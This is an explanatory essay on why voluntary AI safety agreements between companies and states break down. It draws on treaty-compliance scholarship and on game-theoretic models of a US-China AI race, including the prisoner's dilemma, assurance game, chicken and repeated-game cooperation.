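# Why voluntary AI safety agreements break down, and what makes cooperation last

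## What is a voluntary AI safety agreement, and what counts as breaking one?

A voluntary AI safety agreement is an exchange of public promises by companies or governments to limit how they develop or use AI. No court or other authority can force them to keep these promises. The promises may cover which tests a developer runs before releasing a model, how it protects the model from theft, or how fast it builds more capable systems. States made similar promises about weapons, trade and pollution long before AI, and most of the theory in this field comes from those cases.

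The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed one such bargain, called Plan A. As described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), stop advancing their best models in 2035, and start again in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres in the meantime. If one country kept its promise to stop, the other could build up a lead by training in secret, and each government knows that the other has this opportunity.

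Companies face similar pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole field, but they did not promise to slow down themselves.

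### Four kinds of commitment

A company's own safety framework states what dangers the company will test its models for and what safeguards or delays will follow if a model proves dangerous. The company writes the framework, interprets it and can rewrite it. In a pact among companies, competitors promise one another the same conduct, and each accepts limits in return for limits on the others. A company may also make its pledge to a government, which cannot force the company to keep it but can respond to a broken promise with legislation. Governments may also sign a joint declaration that is not legally binding. The standard older example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War declaration on European security and human rights.

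Only some of these are agreements in the strict sense. In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson says that a genuine agreement must involve promises or actions on both sides. By this definition, a company that publishes a framework it would follow whatever its competitors did has made a promise but not an agreement.

The line is harder to draw in practice, as Lipson's account of SALT II shows. The United States never ratified SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, but the Reagan administration observed its limits for years and maintained that it did so unilaterally and voluntarily. Yet it catalogued Soviet "violations" of the unratified text and made its own restraint depend on Soviet restraint. Lipson concludes that the two sides had a tacit agreement. A developer that holds back a model only while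 its rivals hold back theirs is in much the same position, even if it drafted the policy alone.

### What a treaty adds, and what it lacks

A state formally accepts a treaty by ratifying it, which in the United States requires the consent of the Senate. Ratification is slow and exposes the treaty to public dispute. It also shows how much support the treaty has at home and involves officials and private groups who may defend it later. Many treaties also contain a withdrawal clause, which sets out how a party may lawfully leave. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has one, and so did the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences.

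In Lipson's view, the main effect of making an agreement a treaty is that a government loses more by breaking it. A government that makes a solemn, specific and public promise stakes its reputation on keeping it, and accepts this risk so that others will do the same. If it then breaks its word, it will find later agreements harder to reach.

Treaties, unlike domestic contracts, have no outside enforcer, as Lipson argues in an essay abridged in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007). A firm that suffers a breach of contract can go to court, which will usually award damages based on the profit the firm expected. States can take a dispute to an international tribunal only if both consent. Otherwise the injured state must retaliate on its own or, at most, push the violator out of the arrangement. Any state can also leave in practice, whether or not the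 treaty has a withdrawal clause. For these reasons Lipson calls the term "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" in international affairs. A treaty on AI would therefore share the central weakness of a voluntary promise, though breaking it would have worse consequences for the violator.

Scholars of international law treat this difference as one of degree. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures a commitment on three scales: obligation (whether the rule legally binds), precision (how exactly it defines the required conduct) and delegation (how far third parties may interpret and apply it). Hard law scores high on these scales, while soft law falls short on one or more. A company framework can be very precise about which test results will stop a release, yet create no legal obligation and leave every judgement to the company's own staff.

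Governments often have good reasons to prefer informal agreements. They can conclude them quickly, avoid a ratification fight, and amend them when circumstances change, which matters for AI because nobody can fully predict its next capabilities. This flexibility also makes the agreements easier to abandon.

Reputation also protects some promises better than others. A breach does no harm to a party's reputation if nobody sees it, and little harm if it looks excusable, for instance because the other side broke the terms first. Lipson adds that some parties have little use for a good reputation, and that governments in debt care least about their credit when they do not expect to borrow again. By the same logic, a developer or state that expected one advance in AI to settle the competition permanently would have little reason to worry about what future partners thought of it.

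### Ways of defecting

Defection here means taking the action that an agreement rules out, whether openly or in secret. An action can count as defection even if it is legal and breaks no promise.

The plainest way to break an agreement is to leave it. Under the Bretton Woods monetary system, European central banks had an informal understanding that they would not convert their main dollar holdings into gold. Germany and France abandoned this understanding because they believed the United States had already dropped its own tacit commitment to restrain inflation, and the system collapsed. If an agreement has a withdrawal clause, a party can leave without breaching it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) points out that a lawful exit may still weaken the agreement for the remaining parties.

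A party can also stay in an agreement and change its terms. States normally need the other parties' consent to do this. A company changing only its own framework needs no one else's consent, so it can remove an inconvenient limit before reaching it and still comply with the new text.

A party can follow the wording of an agreement but read it so narrowly that it has little effect. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, prohibited import quotas. When American steel producers demanded protection from Japanese competition, lawyers in the Nixon administration devised the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which the exporting side limited its own shipments. This complied with the letter of the rule while achieving much of what a quota would have.

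Negotiators of an AI pause worry most about secret cheating, because a cheater benefits from everyone else's restraint for as long as the deception lasts. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* reports that states have very rarely violated disarmament treaties openly since the Second World War. North Korea claimed full compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty even while it was refusing access to international nuclear inspectors. Because parties can cheat in secret, a lack of open violations is weak evidence that they are keeping their word.

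The last way to defect is to stay out of the agreement. A state or company that never joins has promised nothing, but it can race ahead while the members hold back and gain the same advantage as a member that cheats.

### Failure without bad faith

A party may also fail to meet the terms of an agreement without deciding to break it. Chayes and Chayes argue that parties seldom violate treaties deliberately. They say apparent breaches more often occur because the language is ambiguous, the party lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the promised change takes a long time, as large social and economic changes do. All three have counterparts in AI. For example, a developer might promise in good faith to detect a dangerous capability before release and then find that no reliable test for it exists.

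Ambiguity is the most troublesome of these explanations, because states can also use it as cover for deliberate violations. The ABM Treaty required certain radars to stand "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union built some as far as four hundred kilometres from its border, and it was debatable whether these complied. The United States did not react. The Soviet Union then put a radar at Krasnoyarsk, about seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier American silence had encouraged this choice. The United States also tested limits by placing opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work, although it had agreed under the first SALT agreement not to hinder verification by deliberate concealment. Of the many Soviet arms control violations that the United States alleged, Chayes and Chayes regard only Krasnoyarsk as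 beyond reasonable dispute.

The right response to a violation depends on its cause. If a party misunderstood the terms or could not meet them, clarification and technical help will do more good than punishment, but a party that cheats for gain will accept the help and keep cheating. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can establish statistically how often states comply in general. They adopt a tendency to comply as a working assumption because they find it useful for improving treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but dispute what it shows. States often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so good compliance may only show that the parties promised little. A treaty can also fail completely despite perfect compliance. The members of the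 whaling convention kept fully to its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

The objection of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom applies most strongly to the most demanding AI safety promises. A company that promises to publish a safety report may well fail to do so because of disorganization or delay. But a pause in frontier development would require each party to give up something it badly wants, so the temptation to break the agreement needs separate analysis.

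### The basic game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. The participants are called players, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. In the simplest version of the AI race, two players, A and B, each decide once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's decision. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

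| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

T, R, P and S are one player's possible payoffs. T (3.2) is the payoff from racing alone, R (2.5) from mutual restraint, P (1.0) from mutual racing, and S (0.6) from holding back while the other races. The numbers come from a November 2026 paper by the economist Gan, who uses C for mutual restraint and R for mutual racing.

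They are illustrative, and Gan has not estimated them from data. He assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that sole strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split evenly if both race or both hold back. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys all of this value is 10 per cent if neither races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and holding back costs 0.2. Each payoff is the probability of survival times the value that survives, minus the cost:

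- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- P = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If B holds back, A gets 2.5 by holding back and 3.2 by racing, a difference of 0.7. If B races, A gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by racing, a difference of 0.4. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1.0.

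Each player would have received 2.5 if both had held back. That outcome is not stable, because either could raise its payoff to 3.2 by racing alone. Mutual racing is an equilibrium, because a player who stopped alone would fall from 1.0 to 0.6. A game with payoffs in this order (T > R > P > S) is a prisoner's dilemma. The result does not depend on malice or on a mistake about the danger, since Gan's figures already include the higher risk of catastrophe.

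A promise to hold back changes none of the four payoffs if breaking it carries no penalty. The penalty for breach that Lipson describes can change them. If a player who races against a rival that kept its word loses more than 0.7 in reputation, racing alone yields less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. If the player expects to escape discovery half the time, the penalty has to exceed 1.4. Few would blame a party for racing against a rival that was already racing, so racing in that case still yields 1.0, compared with 0.6 for holding back. A player who expects the other to race will therefore race too, however heavy the penalty for racing first.

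## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if racing looks fairly safe and winning looks very valuable. Gan builds both beliefs into his payoffs. Several critics reject the resulting order, T > R > P > S. The disagreement matters because a penalty for cheating is essential in a prisoner's dilemma, but in some other plausible versions of the race it is unnecessary or useless.

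Gan's formulas make it easy to check how far the order depends on beliefs. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of catastrophe when neither country races, one races and both race, which Gan sets at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With his other inputs unchanged, the payoffs are:

- T = 5(1 − p₁) − 0.8
- R = 3(1 − p₀) − 0.2
- P = 3(1 − p₂) − 0.8
- S = (1 − p₁) − 0.2

Changing Gan's illustrative inputs one at a time shows which beliefs matter and in what direction, but it cannot locate any real government.

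### How the game changes with the inputs

A country may think that racing alone is riskier than Gan assumes. T falls as p₁ rises, and equals R at p₁ = 0.34. Above that point, a country does best to hold back if its rival does, even if nobody would punish it for racing. The race is then an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, since a country that holds back while its rival races still gets less than 1.0.

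Cooperation in such a game requires a good deal of trust. At p₁ = 0.36, racing alone yields 2.4 and holding back alone yields 0.44, so a country should hold back only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that its rival will. At p₁ = 0.40, the threshold is still 67 per cent. A country can therefore prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still rationally race because it sees a one-in-five chance that its rival will race.

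If p₁ is again 0.2 but p₂, the risk when both race, rises above about 0.53, P drops below S, and a country facing a racing rival does better by staying out. This is the game of chicken. In its two stable outcomes, one country races and the other stays out, and each country wants to be the one that races. A country gains the advantage if it can convince the other that it will race regardless.

Chicken also undermines enforcement, because a country that would rather give way than race cannot credibly threaten to resume racing. This problem arises in Gan's model when he replaces his illustrative risks with those of the scenario behind it, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret advance by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters such an advance. Its threat becomes credible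 only after 6.1 months, when safety research during the pause has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe.

If both risks are high enough, neither side needs an agreement to hold back. With p₁ at 0.40 and p₂ at 0.65, for example, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does.

The value of sole control matters as much as the danger. Under Gan's original risks, holding back is again always the better choice if a country values sole control at less than twice bare survival. Between 2 and about 2.67 times, the game is chicken, and it is a prisoner's dilemma only above that.

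In the last case, deadlock, P exceeds R, so both parties would rather race than stop together. Gan excludes this case by assuming that racing always costs more than pausing and adds risk without changing how two racing countries share control. But a developer may earn money from better AI models while it races. With Gan's risks, P would exceed R only if racing brought a net profit of more than 0.7, instead of costing 0.8. A party that put the risk of mutual racing at only 0.15 would prefer to race even without a profit, as long as racing cost less than 0.05. Neither side in a deadlock would sign an agreement to stop, however good its inspections were.

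| Game | Order of payoffs | Change to Gan's inputs that produces it | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | None | Both race |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | Risk from a lone racer above 0.34 | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Risk from mutual racing above 0.53 | One races, the other holds back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Racing earns a net profit above 0.7 | Both race and prefer it |
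| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Sole control worth less than 2 | Both hold back |

### Cutting safety to win

In Gan's game a country either races or holds back, but a real developer can also race with more or less care. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first superintelligence and each choose a level of safety on a continuous scale. Precautions slow a team down, so a team that cuts them is more likely to finish first, but if it does, its system is more likely to cause a disaster.

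*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts how competitive pressure makes teams less careful. Adding teams increases the pressure, since a careful team then has more rivals that might overtake it. Enmity also makes teams less careful, because a team that dreads its rival's victory will accept a greater risk of disaster to stop that rival from winning. More surprisingly, information about rivals' progress also increases the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind could take the lead with a small cut in safety, which gives the leader a reason to cut safety too.

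That result is about knowing how capable a rival is. It does not imply that parties to an agreement should avoid learning whether the others comply, although an inspector in a data centre might learn both.

Armstrong and his co-authors did not allow a disaster to be worse than winning is good. Roussel and colleagues drop this limit in a model of two states, published as a preprint without peer review. Each state either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. Four quantities determine the result:

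- The capability gap between the states sets their chances of winning if both make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, measures how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint affects the outcome.

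We assume that a system built by a racing state has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one built by a pausing state has none. The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in data from over 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. The surveys are consistent with a range of values, because the 38 to 51 per cent figure is a share of researchers and not a probability of catastrophe.

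With equal capabilities, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption, and the prisoner's dilemma falls within it. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in the Trust world, an assurance game in which each will pause if it expects the other to. If C is above 8.9, they are in the Safe Harmony world, where each pauses whatever it expects the other to do.

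A capability gap can produce a fourth world, Subversion. Suppose the leading state would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused, and C is 2. The leader then prefers to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and has the most to lose from an accident. The leader's pause makes racing more attractive to the laggard, which races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

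These boundaries depend on both W and σ. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the range of the Trust world to between about 0.8 and 2.2, so two equal states would pause unconditionally at a much lower C. With σ back at 0.1 and W reduced to 0.7, the range is about 0.8 to 5.9. States have less reason to race when they doubt that a sprint will succeed, or when they expect life after losing to be tolerable.

Gan's baseline looks extreme on this scale. He gives extinction a value of 0, survival under a rival's control 1, and sole control 5. Extinction is then one unit worse than living under a rival's control, and sole control is four units better, so C is only 0.25. If survival were worth more than 3 in his formulas, the game would be chicken instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and above 8 both countries would hold back regardless. Much of the gap between the two models therefore comes from a value judgement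 about how much worse extinction is than living under a rival's control.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since. These show concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still want to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a high W and a low C. Roussel and colleagues also think the room for a moratorium is currently limited.

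### Is a lone racer safe?

The best-known argument that the AI race is an assurance game starts from the assumptions of those who want to race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that the case for such a race needs two premises: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

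Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would see an American project as an existential threat and might attack data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. If the system could defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it. If the builders kept control, a small group would hold unprecedented power at home, which liberal democracy might not survive. Since a state has to avoid all three dangers to win, they conclude that each state would rather both stopped than race, and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game.

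The argument shows that a state racing alone is in danger, but the race is an assurance game only if that danger is large. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. With Gan's other inputs, the combined risk to a state racing alone would have to exceed 34 per cent. Three independent dangers of 13 per cent each would be just enough if each would destroy everything the state values.

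That condition is doubtful for the third danger. The end of liberal democracy would be a catastrophe for American citizens, but the officials or executives who controlled the superintelligence might see their new power as a benefit. If their preferences decided policy, concentrated power would raise T instead of lowering it. The risk of a preventive attack also depends on whether rivals notice the project in time and believe they can stop it. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy would be almost impossible at the required scale. They accept that a rival might not attack if it believed it could win the race itself, but victory would then be far from certain.

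### How much would the winner gain?

Another way to escape the prisoner's dilemma is to question how much winning the race is worth. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first developer of human-level AI would gain what philosophers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination.

They expect military dominance to require a lead over many levels of capability, but AI may advance in small steps, with rivals close behind. The leader would also have to turn advanced software into large numbers of weapons, and robotics is progressing comparatively slowly. Rivals could steal the leading model, since people in the field generally rate AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and only level 5 stops the most capable states. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data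 centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might create a large lead, but it would also make it less likely that any human government controlled the result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum translate their case into payoffs in four steps. They intend only the order of the numbers to carry weight.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
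| The view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race brings severe risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A decisive advantage is doubtful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation reduces the risks further | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The doubts about decisive advantage lower T, the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, only to the level of R, the payoff for mutual restraint. The race becomes an assurance game at the final step, when the paper raises R from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks it describes and might ease military tension. A critic who thinks that inspections would fail, or that rivals would gain little from joint safety work, can accept all the doubts about decisive advantage and still reject the increase in R.

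The table may also understate their case. If the winner could not dominate the loser, the loser would keep more of what it values, so S should rise as T falls. If S rose above 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a racing rival. Gan's formulas behave this way, since a smaller prize turns the game into chicken and then harmony, but never into an assurance game.

Nobody can settle the military question yet. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to act in a crisis. The same holds for the race, because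 a government bases its decisions on the advantage it expects, whether or not that advantage is real.

### What if states care only about power?

People who favour racing often reason in terms of relative power. They think a state should put avoiding a rival's control above almost everything else, so it should race whether or not the rival does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

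The purest form of this view treats subordination as no better than extinction. In Gan's formulas, this means setting the value of survival without control to 0 and leaving everything else unchanged. Racing is then dominant, because T (2.4) exceeds R (1.6) and P (0.4) exceeds S (−0.2). But the two states would still gain from stopping together, because a mutual pause preserves their shares of power and lowers the risk of extinction.

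A state obsessed with power will accept more danger than one that also values survival for its own sake, but not unlimited danger. Racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint (T falls below R) once the lone racer's risk exceeds 40 per cent, compared with 34 per cent in the original game. If the rival is racing, joining in becomes worse than holding back (P falls below S) once the risk from mutual racing exceeds 70 per cent, compared with 53 per cent. The argument for always racing therefore needs a premise about risk as well as one about power, unless the state regards subordination as worse than extinction.

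Firms have a different reason to take risks, because much of the harm may fall on other people. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of having people check it. A firm that deploys AI agents without adequate checks keeps the profit, while hidden errors and failures build up in the wider economy. It is then rational for each firm to deploy without adequate checks, even when all firms would be worse off if they all did so.

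This argument is most convincing for damage that a firm can survive, because owners would already take into account a catastrophe that destroyed them and the firm, to the extent they thought it likely. For lesser harms, Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make the firm pay for the damage, so that careful firms can compete with reckless ones. Such rules would lower T, which companies cannot do by promising one another to be careful.

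### When the two sides see different games

So far both parties have had the same payoffs, but real governments may hold very different beliefs. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing tests measure it poorly. Two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead, how dangerous the systems are and what a lead is worth.

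Verbal descriptions of the AI race do little to settle which game it is. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to match entries from a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The 604 entries that involved several interacting parties fitted three games each on average. The average was raised by the researchers' instruction to include every plausible match, but a phrase such as "arms race" does not specify the payoffs.

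Suppose, using Gan's formulas, that country A puts a lone racer's risk at 0.40 and so sees an assurance game, while country B accepts Gan's original numbers and sees a prisoner's dilemma. B intends to race. If A understands this, it races too, because racing would yield 1.0 and holding back alone only 0.4. An agreement between them needs a penalty large enough to outweigh B's temptation of 0.7, while A needs only the assurance that B will comply.

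A does worse if it mainly fears a mutual race. If it puts that risk at 0.6, it sees a game of chicken and holds back when B races. B then gets 3.2 and A gets 0.6. The party that takes the danger more seriously gets less, so it may have reason to hide its fear. If B sees a deadlock instead, no penalty it would accept is large enough to stop it from racing.

Two countries can also end up racing when neither wants to. If each sees the situation as an assurance game but thinks the other sees it as a prisoner's dilemma, both will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that it was right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that calling a race inevitable could bring one about in this way. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to.

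China's intentions are therefore central to the dispute. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race was under way, citing low government investment in frontier systems, the movement of researchers between countries and the open release of many leading models. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, still judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Sceptics of a pause point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. One company's plans are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do if the United States stopped, and the absence of a crash programme so far is not much stronger evidence.

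Official statements cannot settle the question either, because a government that plans to race can claim to fear catastrophe just as much as one that doesn't. Opening a data centre to foreign inspectors is more informative, because a government that is secretly training a model there has far more to lose by letting them in.

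## How can rivals keep an agreement that nobody enforces?

Rivals can keep an agreement without an enforcer if they expect to face the same choice again and each can respond to cheating by ending its own restraint. Economists study this situation as a repeated game. In a single round of Gan's game, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. When there are more rounds to come, a party that races may lose the other's restraint in later rounds, and that loss can outweigh the gain from racing.

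### The temptation ratio

Suppose A and B play Gan's game once every period, always with T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Both follow the grim trigger rule, which means they hold back until somebody races, then race forever. A party compares keeping the agreement with breaking it by adding up its payoffs across periods. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the party gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's.

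- Keeping the agreement yields R + δR + δ²R + ..., which equals R/(1 − δ).
- Cheating yields T once and P in every later period, which equals T + δP/(1 − δ).

The first sum is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.318.

This fraction, the temptation ratio, divides what a cheater gains while the other side still holds back by what the cheater loses in each period once the other side races too. A government that gives next year's payoff a third of the weight of this year's would keep the agreement. The threshold hardly changes if a catastrophe in one period also ends the game. Even mutual restraint carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in each period, which makes future restraint worth less. But racing raises that risk, and with Gan's numbers the two effects almost cancel out.

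A low discount factor (δ) can reflect doubt that there will be a next period, as well as impatience. A government might weight next year at 0.95 if the contest were certain to continue. If it sees a 70 per cent chance that the contest will be over by then, its effective discount factor is only 0.285 (0.3 × 0.95), and it would cheat.

Cheating may also stay hidden for a while. If A races alone for k periods before B finds out, A collects T in each of those periods before its payoff falls to P, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.318. With k = 4, δ must be at least 0.75, and with k = 12, at least 0.91. A patient government with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would keep the agreement even if it could cheat unnoticed for ten years.

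That conclusion assumes that B's retaliation still works. Suppose instead that a lone racer has a probability w of winning for good in its first period, after which it earns T forever whatever B does. Retaliation then hurts the cheater only if it hasn't already won, so the condition becomes δ(1 − w) ≥ 0.318. At w = 0.5, δ must be at least 0.64. Above w = 0.68, δ would have to exceed 1, so no amount of patience is enough, because a more patient government gives more weight to a permanent victory as well as to future retaliation.

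### Why patience is not enough

Patience makes cooperation possible but not certain. The folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain, as an equilibrium, any feasible pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. In Gan's game, each country can guarantee itself 1.0 by always racing. Patient countries could therefore sustain permanent mutual restraint, or an unequal bargain in which A races alone every third period and B doesn't retaliate, since B would still average about 1.9.

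Permanent mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, no matter how patient the countries are. If B will race whatever A does, A only loses by holding back. Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", as quoted in Dal Bó and Fréchette's (2018) survey of experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Because there are several equilibria, a non-binding agreement can influence which one the countries reach. Signing it can lead each party to expect restraint from the other and settle what both will treat as cheating.

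If A thinks that B will either follow the grim trigger or always race, how confident A must be in B before holding back depends on δ. With δ = 0.5, A should start by holding back if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that B will follow the grim trigger. With δ = 0.9, a 3 per cent chance is enough, because if A is wrong, it loses only 0.4 in one period and can then race too.

Countries need much more trust in each other to cooperate when one side could win permanently. If w = 0.5 and a defeated country is stuck with S forever, A needs to be at least 43 per cent confident in B, even with δ = 0.9. Cooperation is still an equilibrium at these values, but a merely suspicious government could reasonably refuse to start cooperating.

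Cooperation is also harder to sustain when both sides know which round will be the last. In the final round of a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race because nobody can punish them afterwards. In the round before, both know that racing will follow whatever they do, so they have no reason to hold back then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so in theory neither side ever cooperates. In practice, people often cooperate early in such games, but Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation always drops close to zero in the last round. In an assurance game, cooperation can last to the end, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the final round.

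A pause with a published end date, such as the one Plan A would run from 2035 to 2040, does not have to unravel, because the two countries will keep dealing with each other after it ends. The argument that a known end date makes cooperation unravel does apply if they expect the race after 2040 to be decisive and to happen regardless of how they behave during the pause.

### Reciprocity and shifting power

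The most famous evidence for cooperation without an enforcer comes from computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the first, 14 game theorists submitted strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. The second drew 62 entries, and each round had a 0.99654 probability of being followed by another, so half of the games would be expected to last at least 200 rounds. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 2006) reports that the most robust strategy was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It never defected first, but it answered every defection and returned to cooperation as soon as the other player did.

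Tit for tat punishes less than the grim trigger, so it works only if the parties are slightly more patient. In Gan's game, a country that races once and then returns to restraint gains 0.7 immediately and loses 1.9 in the next period, when it holds back while the other retaliates. That loss deters the country only if its discount factor is at least 0.37. Unlike the grim trigger, tit for tat lets the parties recover from a mistake.

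The tournaments are weaker evidence about AI than their fame suggests. They measured how well each strategy did against the others that people happened to submit, in very long games where no single move could eliminate an opponent. Rivals negotiating an AI pause can't be sure that they will interact 200 times, or that they will survive the first time another party breaks the agreement.

In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) applied the theory to governments. They argued that cooperation between states depends largely on how far their interests overlap, how much the future matters to them and how many states are involved. The future matters more when governments look far ahead, the stakes are similar from one round to the next, and reliable news of a change in behaviour arrives quickly. This helps to explain why states cooperate more easily on trade than on security.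 A government can seldom eliminate a trading partner with one move, but a surprise attack may end a military rivalry. The weight of the next round relative to the current one, w, is therefore high in a tariff dispute but could be close to zero in a race to superintelligence.

Axelrod and Keohane also thought that reciprocity depends on the links between issues and on the institutions in which states negotiate. Linking issues can strengthen deterrence. If B responded to racing by racing too and by imposing trade sanctions that reduced A's payoff by a further 0.5 in each period, the threshold for δ would fall from 0.318 to 0.26. But a government that misreads its rival's conduct may retaliate even though the rival has kept the agreement.

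Repeated-game calculations usually assume that the parties' strength stays the same. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows how a rapid shift in power can destroy a bargain even when both sides know everything relevant and would gain from peace. Suppose two states divide something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it and give the rest to the winner. The stronger state would win with a probability of 80 per cent today but only 50 per cent next year. Fighting today is worth 64 to it, which is 80 per cent of the remaining 80. Next year its rival could expect 40 from a war and would accept no less, so the declining state would get at most 60 by waiting. It therefore attacks now, although both would prefer a permanent split of 70 to 30. The rising state would promise to accept 30, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise once it is stronger.

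A leading AI developer has the same worry about a pause that lets its rival catch up. Whether it should accept the pause depends on how fast power shifts compared with how destructive the conflict would be. If war destroyed 30 in Powell's setting, fighting today would be worth only 56 to the stronger state and waiting would be worth up to 65, so it could do better by letting its rival grow. A serious shared danger can therefore make a leader willing to give up its lead.

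### A race against a moving safety threshold

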